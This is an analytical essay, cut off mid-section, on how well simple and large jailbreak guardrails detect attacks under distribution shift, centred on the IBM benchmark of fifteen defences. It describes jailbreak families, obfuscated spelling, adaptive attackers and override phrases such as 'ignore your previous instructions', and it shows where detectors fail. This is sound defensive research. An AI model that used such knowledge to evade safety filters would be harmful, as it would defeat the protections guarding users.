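# Do simple baselines rival state-of-the-art jailbreak guardrails under distribution shift?

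## Jailbreak detectors, baselines and distribution shift

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that this safety training would normally make it refuse. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who has no rules. Others put the request into a cipher or a rare language, or add a string of gibberish that a search algorithm found. Safety training does not stop all of these, so developers also use guardrails, which are detectors outside or alongside the model that label prompts or replies as acceptable or not.

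Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge"), put the arrangement formally. An attacker writes a prompt $P$, the model returns a reply $R$, and a judge decides whether $R$ meets the attacker's harmful goal $G$. If the guardrail inspects the prompt, the attack succeeds only when

$$\text{Assess}(P)=\text{allow}\quad\text{and}\quad\text{Judge}(R,G)=\text{true}.$$

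A jailbreak prompt has to evade the guardrail and still get the model to comply. Disguising a request enough to evade the guardrail may also leave the model unable to follow it, so a prompt that the guardrail misses is not always a successful attack. Most comparisons of guardrails measure only evasion.

Guardrails differ enormously in size and cost. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM Research, reported that simple baselines can compete with many state-of-the-art guardrails on data from outside their training set. A baseline is a simpler method that researchers run alongside a new one to see how much the added complexity helps. How much this finding matters depends on how jailbreaks are defined in the test set, which baselines count as simple, how the test data differ from the training data, and which metric is used.

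### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

"Write a phishing email to a pensioner" is a plain harmful request, which a model with ordinary safety training should refuse. A jailbreak wraps such a request in something meant to defeat the refusal. In a prompt injection, text from an attacker overrides the instructions that an application or its user gave the model. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. A prompt that makes a translation tool write computer code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. A role-play prompt sent to a model with no application around it can be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection because there are no instructions to override.

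The literature uses "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Zizzo and colleagues treat jailbreaks as one way of carrying out a prompt injection, whereas Meta's documentation for *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, a widely available detector, lists jailbreaks and injections as separate kinds of "prompt attack". *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) uses "prompt injections" to mean jailbreaks.

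Datasets also mix the targets. The malicious side of the IBM benchmark labels Do-Not-Answer (plain harmful questions), AutoDAN (jailbreaks made by a genetic algorithm) and attempts to extract a hidden system prompt (injections) all as "jailbreak". *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, NVIDIA's description of another detector, counts all 520 AdvBench entries as jailbreak attempts, although AdvBench is mainly known as a list of undisguised harmful requests.

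This can determine which detector scores higher in a comparison. Meta's detector flags prompts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful. By that rule it should let the phishing request through, which would lower its recall on any test set that labels the request a jailbreak. A content filter should let through a harmless prompt that says "ignore your previous instructions", and would lose recall if the test set labels that prompt a jailbreak.

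Some datasets do separate harmfulness from adversarial form. ToxicChat contains requests from real users of an online demo, and its annotators gave 2,853 of them a separate label for each property, according to *WildGuard* (2024). WildJailbreak has four classes, one for each combination of the two properties, including 82,728 harmful prompts in adversarial form and 78,710 harmless prompts that only look like jailbreaks. Testing whether a detector has learned to recognise the adversarial form, the topic or both requires such data.

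### Detectors in order of complexity

Nearly every detector gives each prompt a numerical score and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detector gives every prompt the same score and flags them all. Nobody would deploy it, but it needs no data and catches every attack, so it is a useful minimum standard for comparing other detectors.

Other filters use perplexity or length. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores higher than fluent prose. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two such filters. The first divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it catches long, fluent prompts. On NVIDIA's data it detected 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of the other prompts. The second flags prompts whose beginning or end has very high perplexity, a sign of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised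 string of nonsense. It caught 49 of 50 GCG prompts, but NVIDIA had set the threshold from the perplexities of 50 such prompts, so this result is weak evidence of how well the filter would detect new attacks. Wang and colleagues note that perplexity filters of this type work only against unreadable suffixes.

A *word-count classifier* is a classical model (logistic regression, a random forest, naive Bayes) that takes counts of words or of short word or character sequences as input. The IBM version lower-cases the prompt, treats each word and punctuation mark as a feature, and classifies the prompt with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the result. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses TF-IDF weights, which count a word more heavily if it is rare in the rest of the corpus. These classifiers mostly ignore word order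 and give no weight to words that never occurred in training.

A classical classifier can also work on *text embeddings*. An embedding model pretrained on large amounts of text converts the prompt into a fixed-length vector, which is the classifier's only input. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) studies this design, and NVIDIA ships a version that uses a random forest to turn a vector of 768 numbers into a label and a confidence score. LangKit's injection detector uses no classifier and instead measures how close the prompt's vector is to the vectors of known jailbreaks.

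A *small fine-tuned encoder* is a language model of roughly 100 to 200 million parameters, such as BERT or DeBERTa, that developers train further to classify prompts. It processes the words in context, and its last layer outputs a probability. In Meta's example for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" gets a jailbreak score of 0.001, and a prompt that begins by telling the model to ignore its instructions gets 1.000.

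An *activation probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that uses a large language model's internal activations at some layer as the model processes a prompt. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability, without prompting the model for a verdict. The probe adds almost no computation if the model is running anyway, but it needs access to the model's internals.

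A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model that an operator asks, in a prompt and without further training, whether an input is harmful or a jailbreak. It answers yes or no, and if the operator can read the model's output probabilities, the probability of "yes" can serve as a score. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* warns that running such a check on all prompts can be expensive, and offers the perplexity filters as the low-cost alternative. A *fine-tuned guard model* is a language model, often with several billion parameters, that its developers have trained to give safety verdicts. Granite Guardian, for example, is built on an 8-billion-parameter model and answers "yes" or "no".

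Zizzo and colleagues call both their random forest on word counts and their fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2 classifiers "simple", but these kinds of classifiers can differ widely in cost. Majhi and colleagues put the cost per million prompts at $0.17 for a word-count classifier, $7.68 for a DeBERTa classifier and $13.54 for a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters. DeBERTa therefore costs about 45 times as much as the word-count classifier, while the 2-billion-parameter model costs less than twice as much as DeBERTa.

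The main difference between simple baselines is perhaps pretraining rather than price. A word-count classifier learns only from its labelled examples. An encoder, an embedding model and a probed language model are all pretrained on language, so they may be able to connect an unfamiliar word with a familiar one. A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier can be, but it depends on a model with billions of parameters. A result for one "simple baseline" therefore does not carry over to another.

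### Five kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Zizzo and colleagues divide their data into familiar and unfamiliar sets, and point out that this division holds only for the classifiers they trained. Outsiders usually cannot tell which public datasets a vendor used to train its product.

The easiest distribution shift to arrange is a *new dataset*. Researchers train on some sources and test on others, or hold out each source in turn for testing. This changes the attacks, the benign prompts, the typical length, the formatting and the labelling rules all at once. Majhi and colleagues ran both a random split, with nine sources shuffled together, and a split by source, with four for training and the other five for testing.

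A *new jailbreak family* is a narrower change. For example, a detector trained on role-play attacks is tested on encoded ones, ideally with everything else held constant. The definition of a family depends on the taxonomy. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists seven: impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, goal-conflicting attacks, and data poisoning. A new dataset may not contain a new family, since two datasets can share the same role-play templates, and a single dataset may contain several families.

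In a *later date* shift, the detector is unchanged, but the prompts were written after it was trained. This happens to any deployed guardrail between updates. The prompts include both old and new jailbreak families, in uncontrolled proportions.

*Disguised spelling* changes the characters in a prompt but keeps its wording. Majhi and colleagues tested this with a program that replaced letters with look-alike digits and symbols (an "a" became "4" or "@"), swapped or dropped characters inside words, and inserted invisible Unicode characters. They transformed the benign prompts as well as the attacks, so odd spelling alone could not identify an attack.

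The last shift is an *attacker who adapts to the detector*. The attacker tries prompts against the guardrail, or studies a copy of it, and keeps whatever passes. Unlike in the other four shifts, the test prompts depend on the guardrail being tested, so no fixed test set can represent them. Meta lists adaptive attacks among the limitations of its own model. Researchers seldom test for them in at least one neighbouring field. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the logs of AI agents, and found one that included an adaptive attacker.

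### Recall, false positives, precision, F1 and AUC

After a detector has judged a test set, every prompt falls into one of four groups: attacks it flagged (true positives, $TP$), attacks it missed (false negatives, $FN$), benign prompts it flagged (false positives, $FP$) and benign prompts it let through (true negatives, $TN$). Recall is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

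$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\quad \text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\quad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\quad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Recall is computed only on attacks and the false positive rate only on benign prompts, so adding more benign prompts of the same kind to a test set changes neither. Precision and F1 use both classes, so they change with the share of attacks in the test set even if the detector stays the same.

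The detector that flags everything shows how far. Take $N$ prompts with attack share $p$. All $pN$ attacks become true positives, all $(1-p)N$ benign prompts become false positives, and nothing slips through. Hence

$$F_1=\frac{2pN}{2pN+(1-p)N}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This is also the highest expected F1 for a detector with no information. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* by considering a detector that flags $c$ of $N$ prompts at random. Its expected F1 is $2cp/(pN+c)$, which rises with $c$, so flagging all $N$ prompts is optimal whenever the attack share $p$ is above zero.

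In this field's test sets, $p$ is often close to 0 or 1. The unfamiliar data in the IBM benchmark hold 376 malicious and 10,327 benign prompts, so $p$ is about 0.035 and flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.07. The held-out sources of Majhi and colleagues hold 3,196 malicious and 100 benign prompts, so $p$ is about 0.97 and flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.98. Now suppose a detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.02 on both sets.

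| Test set | Attack share | F1 of flagging everything | F1 at recall 0.80, FPR 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, unfamiliar data | 3.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Majhi and colleagues, held-out sources | 97% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The detector behaves identically in both rows. In the first, its F1 is ten times that of a baseline that ignores the prompt. In the second, its F1 is higher but falls below the baseline's. F1 scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared unless their test sets contain the same share of attacks.

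AUC avoids this trap because it depends on neither the threshold nor the attack share. It is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random benign prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But AUC averages over all thresholds, including those at which the guardrail would block half of all ordinary users, so a small difference in AUC can hide a large difference in how many attacks a guardrail catches at a usable threshold. On Meta's private benchmark, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks when the threshold was set to flag 1% of benign prompts. Its successor had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 97.5% at the same setting.

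It is fairer to compare recall at a matched false positive rate, with each detector's threshold set so that all of them flag the same share of benign prompts. This requires scores, but several guardrails return only a verdict, so the IBM benchmark reports no AUC for Llama Guard 2 or Granite Guardian. If only one detector lacks scores, the others can still be tuned to match its false positive rate.

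### Precision when attacks are rare

Jailbreaks probably make up a small part of what people type into most chatbots, and a test set with a large share of attacks then gives far too rosy a picture of precision. If $r$ is recall and $f$ the false positive rate, precision at attack share $p$ is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}.$$

NVIDIA reports a false positive rate of 0.0042 and a false negative rate of 0.0435 for its random forest on embeddings, which means a recall of 0.9565. If half of 100,000 prompts are attacks, a detector with these error rates flags 47,825 attacks and 210 benign prompts, for a precision of 99.6%. If one prompt in a hundred is an attack, it flags about 957 attacks and 416 benign prompts, and precision falls to 70%. At one in a thousand, it flags about 96 of the 100 attacks and 420 benign prompts, and precision falls to 19%. About four in five flagged prompts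 are then benign, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

Security researchers have long known about this effect, which *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection. People still overlook it. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of each test set, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but at an attack share of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every true one.

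The formula assumes that the false positive rate is the same in use as in the test, and that rate is often the less reliable number. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the proportion of hard negatives (benign cases that resemble attacks), that detector's precision at the same 2% ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. NVIDIA expects its perplexity filters to raise significantly more false alarms on code and non-English text. A guardrail for a programming assistant therefore needs a false positive rate measured on programmers' prompts.

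## The IBM benchmark of fifteen defences

Zizzo and colleagues first presented their benchmark at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and released a longer version in February 2025. The longer version tests fifteen defences on the same prompts and reports overall recall, precision, F1 and accuracy, but it gives false positive rates only by dataset, in heat maps. Overall false positive rates can be calculated from the other figures, and they change how some of the comparisons look.

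### Training and test data

The team split 27 datasets into 18 familiar ones for training and nine unfamiliar ones held out for testing. Ten of the familiar datasets contain attacks. The largest are AART, with 3,224 harmful prompts that a language model generated from recipes, and SAP, with 1,600 prompts that a model wrote in imitation of human-written examples. Another 1,000 come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Seven datasets are benign, including 256,026 simulated conversations from UltraChat and 12,697 yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google. The eighteenth, XSTest, mixes real attacks with harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

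Zizzo and colleagues used 64% of each familiar dataset for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. They removed duplicates within and across datasets, but do not say whether only exact matches counted as duplicates. To limit the running time of the slower defences, they sampled at most 2,000 prompts per dataset for the tests. The familiar test set has 9,543 benign and 1,844 malicious prompts.

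The unfamiliar test set has 10,327 benign prompts and only 376 malicious ones. Its attacks come from four sources:

| Source | Prompts listed | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 204 | jailbreaks that users typed into a public demo of the Vicuna model |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | plain harmful requests written by ChatGPT |
| JailbreakChat | 79 | jailbreaks from a website that collected them |
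| ChatGPT DAN | 18 | "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts |

These add up to 401, so 25 prompts were dropped before the test, presumably as duplicates. The five named sources of benign prompts (Dolly, Human Preference, instruction-dataset, Orca DPO Pairs and PIQA) can supply at most 8,327 under the 2,000-prompt cap, which is 2,000 fewer than the reported total. ToxicChat probably supplied the rest, since the paper's overview lists it as a source of both benign prompts and jailbreaks, though the detailed description mentions only its jailbreaks.

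### Four trained classifiers and eleven ready-made defences

The team trained four of the fifteen detectors itself: a random forest on word counts, and classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2. The developers of the other eleven may have trained on any of the 27 datasets.

Some of the ready-made defences are trained detectors. Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3.0 are fine-tuned guard models with 8 billion parameters each, and Protect AI's detector is a fine-tuned DeBERTa. The team also used two commercial services, Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI Moderation. OpenAI Moderation scores a text in eleven categories of harmful content, and the team took the highest score as the jailbreak score. The ready-made defences also include LangKit's injection detector and a perplexity filter, which flags any prompt that is harder for GPT-2 to predict than every prompt in AdvBench.

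The other four rely on a general-purpose chat model. The simplest sends the prompt to Vicuna-13B and searches the reply for phrases such as "I cannot". SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt, since the alterations may break a fragile attack string and lead Vicuna to refuse. LangKit's proactive defence asks the model to repeat a secret string alongside the user's prompt. If the string is missing from the reply, the prompt has probably hijacked the model. The last, an input rail in the style of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, asks Vicuna whether the prompt complies with a company policy.

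### Results on unfamiliar prompts

DeBERTa's figures show how to recover a false positive rate. Its recall of 0.91 means that it caught about 342 of the 376 attacks. Its precision of 0.533 means that those 342 made up 53.3% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 642 prompts, of which 300 were benign. Dividing 300 by 10,327 gives 2.9%. In general, for recall $r$, precision $q$, $M$ malicious prompts and $B$ benign ones,

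$$\text{FPR}=\frac{rM}{B}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The last column of the table comes from this formula, except for the perplexity filter and the NeMo-style rail. Their rounded precision is too small to invert reliably, so their values come from the reported accuracy.

| Defence | AUC | Recall | Precision | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (trained by the team) | 0.951 | 0.396 | 0.987 | 0.02% |
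| BERT (trained by the team) | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.471 | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa (trained by the team) | 0.976 | 0.910 | 0.533 | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 (trained by the team) | 0.969 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 1.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | – | 0.944 | 0.398 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | – | 0.497 | 0.453 | 2.2% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.772 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 1.5% |
| LangKit injection detection | 0.954 | 0.654 | 0.603 | 1.6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | – | 0.585 | 0.880 | 0.3% |
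| OpenAI Moderation | 0.905 | 0.074 | 0.651 | 0.1% |
| Vicuna refusals | – | 0.457 | 0.159 | 8.8% |
| LangKit proactive defence | – | 0.614 | 0.139 | 14% |
| Perplexity filter | – | 0.003 | 0.001 | 15% |
| SmoothLLM | – | 0.559 | 0.096 | 19% |
| NeMo-style rail | – | 0.519 | 0.029 | 62.5% |

DeBERTa caught far more attacks than Llama Guard 2 but also flagged slightly more benign prompts, so that comparison doesn't show which is better. The GPT-2 classifier caught more attacks than Llama Guard 2 (284 against 187) and raised fewer false alarms (129 against 226). On both measures, the GPT-2 classifier beats eight of the eleven ready-made defences, and the random forest beats a ninth, OpenAI Moderation.

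Azure and Granite Guardian are the two exceptions. Azure caught 220 attacks with about 30 false alarms, and no trained classifier had both a higher recall and a lower false positive rate. Granite Guardian had the highest recall of all fifteen, catching 13 more attacks than DeBERTa but wrongly flagging about 237 more benign prompts. DeBERTa might catch as many attacks if its threshold were lowered until it flagged 5.2% of benign prompts, as Granite Guardian did, but the paper doesn't test this. The 13-attack gap is also small enough to be partly due to chance.

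Most of this would not show up in F1 scores. Granite Guardian has an F1 of 0.560 and the random forest 0.565, although Granite Guardian caught 94% of the attacks and the random forest 40%. Accuracy is even more misleading, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.965 on this test set, slightly higher than Llama Guard 2 (0.961) and much higher than Granite Guardian (0.948).

The chat-model defences performed poorly, but their results depend heavily on how the team set them up. The policy in the NeMo-style rail forbids harmful content, and also prompts that contain code, ask for code to be executed or share personal information. Plenty of ordinary requests break these rules. Zizzo's team also extended the original NeMo wording and ran the rail on Vicuna-13B, so its false positive rate of 62.5% is little evidence of how a current general-purpose model would perform as a judge.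 SmoothLLM's false alarms on familiar data were concentrated in the Google questions and XSTest. Zizzo and colleagues point out that SmoothLLM's original evaluation had not revealed this weakness on benign prompts.

The perplexity filter, which works only against unreadable text, caught one of the 376 attacks.

### What happened to the false positives under shift

DeBERTa's precision fell from 0.978 on familiar data to 0.533 on unfamiliar data. Part of the fall comes from the makeup of the test sets, because attacks are 16% of the familiar set but only 3.5% of the unfamiliar one. Even if DeBERTa's false positive rate had stayed at 0.4%, its precision would have fallen to about 0.89. The rest of the fall comes from a sevenfold rise in that rate, to 2.9%. Recall dropped only from 0.963 to 0.91. So the shift hurt DeBERTa mainly by making it flag more benign prompts, which an operator would notice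 as blocked customers.

Some of that rise may not be a failure to generalise. The team didn't train Granite Guardian or Llama Guard 2, yet their false positive rates also rose, from 1.9% to 5.2% and from 0.8% to 2.2%. This suggests that the unfamiliar benign prompts are harder for all the detectors, or that some of them aren't benign. The team treated the whole Human Preference dataset as benign, but it consists of prompts that people sent to anonymous chatbots to compare them, and some of those people presumably tried a jailbreak. If a detector correctly flags such a prompt, it is counted as a false positive. Still, the roughly threefold rise for the two large guards is well short of DeBERTa's sevenfold rise.

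The unfamiliar attacks, by contrast, were no harder for several of the untouched detectors. Between the familiar and unfamiliar sets, recall rose slightly for Granite Guardian, from 0.916 to 0.944, and more for the injection detectors from LangKit (0.406 to 0.654) and Protect AI (0.217 to 0.551). Llama Guard 2's recall fell from 0.733 to 0.497. The familiar set contains many plain harmful requests, while the unfamiliar set has proportionally more role-play scripts. This difference helped detectors built to recognise the form of an attack and hurt Llama Guard 2, which is built to recognise harmful content.

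### The random forest's threshold

Of the four classifiers, the main result comes from the fine-tuned encoders and the GPT-2 classifier, all of them small models. Zizzo and colleagues write that the random forest does not generalise well to the unfamiliar data, and they recommend it only as a lightweight defence that an operator can retrain continually as new attacks appear.

The forest's recall of 0.396 is low, but it flagged only about two of 10,327 benign prompts, and its AUC of 0.951 is slightly higher than BERT's. It ranked attacks above benign prompts about as well as BERT did but applied a much stricter cut-off. The same pattern appeared on familiar data, where its AUC was 0.99 and its recall 0.618. The training mix is a plausible cause. The familiar datasets list about 338,000 benign prompts and 9,500 attacks, and in a forest trained on such a mixture without reweighting, a majority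 of trees will seldom vote to flag an attack.

How much recall would a lower threshold recover? The AUC gives a limited answer. It equals the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. Let $r(f)$ be the recall at false positive rate $f$. To the left of $f$ the curve can be no higher than $r(f)$, and to the right of it no higher than 1. Therefore

$$\text{AUC}\le f\,r(f)+(1-f),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(f)\ge 1-\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{f}.$$

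An AUC of 0.951 means the forest must catch at least 51% of attacks when it flags 10% of benign prompts. At a 5% false positive rate, the AUC implies a minimum of only 2%. At 3%, where BERT and DeBERTa operate, it implies no minimum beyond the 39.6% recall already measured, though the true recall may be much higher. The threshold clearly explains part of the forest's low recall, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether the forest would match an encoder at an acceptable false positive rate.

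LangKit's injection detector deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because it has a higher AUC (0.954) than the forest and BERT without using a trained classifier. However, LangKit has not published the list of known jailbreaks it compares each prompt to, so the list could well include JailbreakChat's prompts.

### Memory and latency

The team timed each defence on 100 random prompts, one at a time, and repeated this ten times. The figures below are for an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, except for the random forest, which ran on ten processor cores.

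| Defence | Memory (GB) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LangKit injection detection | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| DeBERTa | 0.37 | 0.019 |
| Random forest | 0.42 | 0.014 |
| BERT | 0.44 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 | 0.55 | 0.013 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 16.1 | 0.14 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 16.3 | 0.95 |
| NeMo-style rail | 26.0 | 0.49 |
| SmoothLLM | 13.5 | 18 |

DeBERTa has similar recall to Granite Guardian but needs about a fortieth of the memory and a fiftieth of the time, which is the strongest practical argument for the encoders. The exact time ratio is only a rough guide, because speed also depends on the software around a model. Llama Guard 2 and Granite Guardian are about the same size, but one took nearly seven times as long as the other. The random forest is no smaller or faster than the encoders here, but it runs without a graphics card.

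Encoders also accept only a limited length of text at once, so the operator has to split longer prompts and check each piece, which takes more time. This particularly affects jailbreak prompts, which tend to be longer than ordinary ones. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that jailbreak prompts on Reddit averaged 502 tokens (words or parts of words), against 179 for ordinary prompts shared there.

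Some of the defences also take less work to update than others. An operator can update a perplexity filter by adjusting one number, LangKit's detector by adding examples to its list, and the NeMo-style rail by editing its prompt. The trained classifiers need retraining.

### How new the unfamiliar attacks were

The benchmark tests generalisation only to the extent that its unfamiliar attacks differ from those in its training data. One of its training sets, Jailbreak Prompts, comes from Shen and colleagues, who gathered prompts from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and May 2023. They identified 666 jailbreaks, 78 of them from JailbreakChat. The IBM team used 652 of the 666 as familiar data, and used 79 prompts that it downloaded from JailbreakChat in January 2024 as unfamiliar data.

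Both sides of the split therefore included prompts from the same website, JailbreakChat, so it was not an independent source of new attacks. This does not prove that the classifiers had seen the test prompts, because the site may have changed in the eight months between the two downloads, a fifth of the familiar prompts never went into training, and the team removed duplicates across datasets. The test lost at most 25 of its 401 unfamiliar attacks, so most of the JailbreakChat prompts must have stayed in it, though the team could have deleted their duplicates from the training data instead. If the team removed only exact copies, versions with a changed name or an extra line would have remained on both sides.

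MaliciousInstruct has a different problem, which is that its prompts resemble some of the training data. Its creators had ChatGPT write 20 harmful instructions in each of ten categories, such as theft, hacking and tax fraud, and kept 100 after review. ChatGPT in its normal mode refused all 100, so these are plain harmful requests with no jailbreak added. The IBM paper describes them as similar to AdvBench, whose harmful behaviours appear in the training data in three forms: unmodified, with GCG's optimised suffixes, and as the starting point for AutoDAN's attacks. A classifier that has learned to recognise requests of this type needs to generalise only a little further to catch the 100 new ones.

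ToxicChat is the most independent of the four sources and supplies about half of the attacks. But its users entered their prompts between 30 March and 12 April 2023, while Shen and colleagues were midway through collecting theirs, and any of them could have pasted in a script that was circulating on Reddit. The unfamiliar set has no source devoted to ciphers, rare languages or multi-turn attacks. It tests a shift to new datasets but contains little that would count as a new jailbreak family.

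### Two readings, and a third

Zizzo and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results and do not choose between them. Openly available data may already cover the range of jailbreaks well enough, in which case small classifiers give competitive protection with a fraction of the compute. Alternatively, defences based on large language models may generalise better, but researchers have no public data rich enough to demonstrate it.

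The overlap counts heavily against the first reading. Showing that open data cover the attacks people actually use would require test attacks collected independently of the training data, but at least a quarter to a half of the test attacks were close to that data. The second reading fits better, but it is only a claim that evidence is missing. The benchmark doesn't demonstrate the hidden advantage of large models either, unless one counts the 13 additional attacks that Granite Guardian caught, which came with more false alarms.

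The difference may lie mostly in the training data, rather than in model size as both readings assume. The four classifiers were trained on 18 datasets in which the team labelled plain harmful requests, prompt injections and jailbreaks all as "jailbreak", and the test used the same convention. The ready-made guardrails were built to detect other things. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the model detects prompt injections but not jailbreaks, and it had a recall of 99.7% on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training data.

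That detector provides something close to a controlled comparison, because Protect AI built it on the same pretrained DeBERTa as the IBM baseline. On the unfamiliar prompts, one has an AUC of 0.772 and the other 0.976. Model complexity cannot explain this gap, because the two have the same architecture and size. The teams trained them with different examples, labels and settings. If training data can change a DeBERTa's AUC that much, it could also explain much of the gap between a DeBERTa and Llama Guard 2. Separating the effects of size and data would require fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 18 datasets, which the benchmark does not do.

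Under any of these readings, an operator who has labelled prompts resembling the expected traffic can probably do better by fine-tuning a small encoder than by installing most of the guardrails available in 2024. But the benchmark is weak evidence about how detectors handle attacks that nobody has labelled yet.

The comparison is somewhat more credible because the strongest guardrail, Granite Guardian, is IBM's own product. Eight of the benchmark's ten authors also appear on the Granite Guardian paper (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Granite Guardian*), so they had little incentive to make it look bad. However, they may have trained it on some of the benchmark's datasets. Several of them also worked on MoJE, a guardrail built from classical classifiers on word counts, so the team had an interest in simpler guardrails too.

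### Inconsistencies in the published results

The workshop abstract by Zizzo and colleagues reports 18 defences, and the 2025 version reports 15. The conclusion is worded the same way in both, and the later paper does not explain which three defences are missing or why.

The paper reports identical results for Azure, to the third decimal, on the familiar and unfamiliar prompts, but they can be correct for only one of the two sets. A recall of 0.585 and a precision of 0.88 would give an accuracy of 0.92 on the familiar data and 0.983 on the unfamiliar data, and the paper reports 0.983 for both. The results are therefore probably correct for the unfamiliar data and were copied into the familiar table by mistake. Azure's recall on the two sets pooled is 0.264, which implies a recall of about 0.20 on the familiar data.

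The pooled results give OpenAI Moderation a recall of 0.845 and an accuracy of 0.086. That recall is inconsistent with the separate results, where it is 0.171 and 0.074, since no average of those two numbers can be 0.845. "Flagged" and "not flagged" were almost certainly swapped. Combining the separate results gives a pooled recall of 0.155 and an accuracy of 0.914, and subtracting each from 1 gives exactly the published figures. Neither error affects the four trained classifiers, whose recall, precision and accuracy on the unfamiliar data are consistent with one another.

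### Guardrails that have since been replaced

All the ready-made defences date from 2024 or earlier. The Azure service was a preview version from October 2023. The OpenAI model, text-moderation-007, has been unavailable through OpenAI's API since October 2025. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced its replacement, which improved by 42% on an internal test in 40 languages, but that result doesn't show how many English-language jailbreaks the new model would catch.

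Granite Guardian 3.0 was a strong guardrail for its time. It ranked among the top three on GuardBench, an independent leaderboard with 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. Later versions have not obviously made it obsolete. IBM Research (2026) reports that version 4.1, released in April 2026, has an F1 of 0.79 on IBM's own out-of-distribution safety tests, slightly below the 0.81 of version 3.3.

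Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a later ready-made guardrail, is much smaller than Llama Guard 2. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, which puts Prompt Guard 2 in the same size class as the encoders that IBM used as baselines.

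## Small trained classifiers against ready-made guardrails

In the IBM benchmark, small encoders that the team trained beat most of the ready-made guardrails. Five other studies report similar wins for light detectors, which use word counts, text embeddings, character sequences or small recurrent networks. The wins come mostly on test prompts closely related to the data used to train or tune the detector. Four of the five also tested on other material, and in each of those tests the light detector lost to at least one competitor.

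### How MoJE turns a prompt into a decision

*MoJE* (Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024), short for "mixture of jailbreak experts", combines several word-count classifiers into one guardrail. Each classifier, or "expert", handles one kind of attack.

MoJE splits the prompt into words and treats each punctuation mark as a separate word, because attacks such as GCG rely on odd punctuation. It then counts how often each of the 30,298 words in its vocabulary occurs and passes the counts to four experts. Each expert is either a logistic regression or an XGBoost model (a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), whichever did better in validation. Expert $j$ returns a probability $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ that the prompt with word counts $\mathbf{x}$ is an attack. All four experts were trained on the same benign prompts, but each was trained on a different attack dataset: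 harmful requests from AdvBench, password-stealing prompts from Gandalf, GCG attacks on Vicuna, or the 666 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues first collected.

MoJE combines the $l=4$ probabilities into one score:

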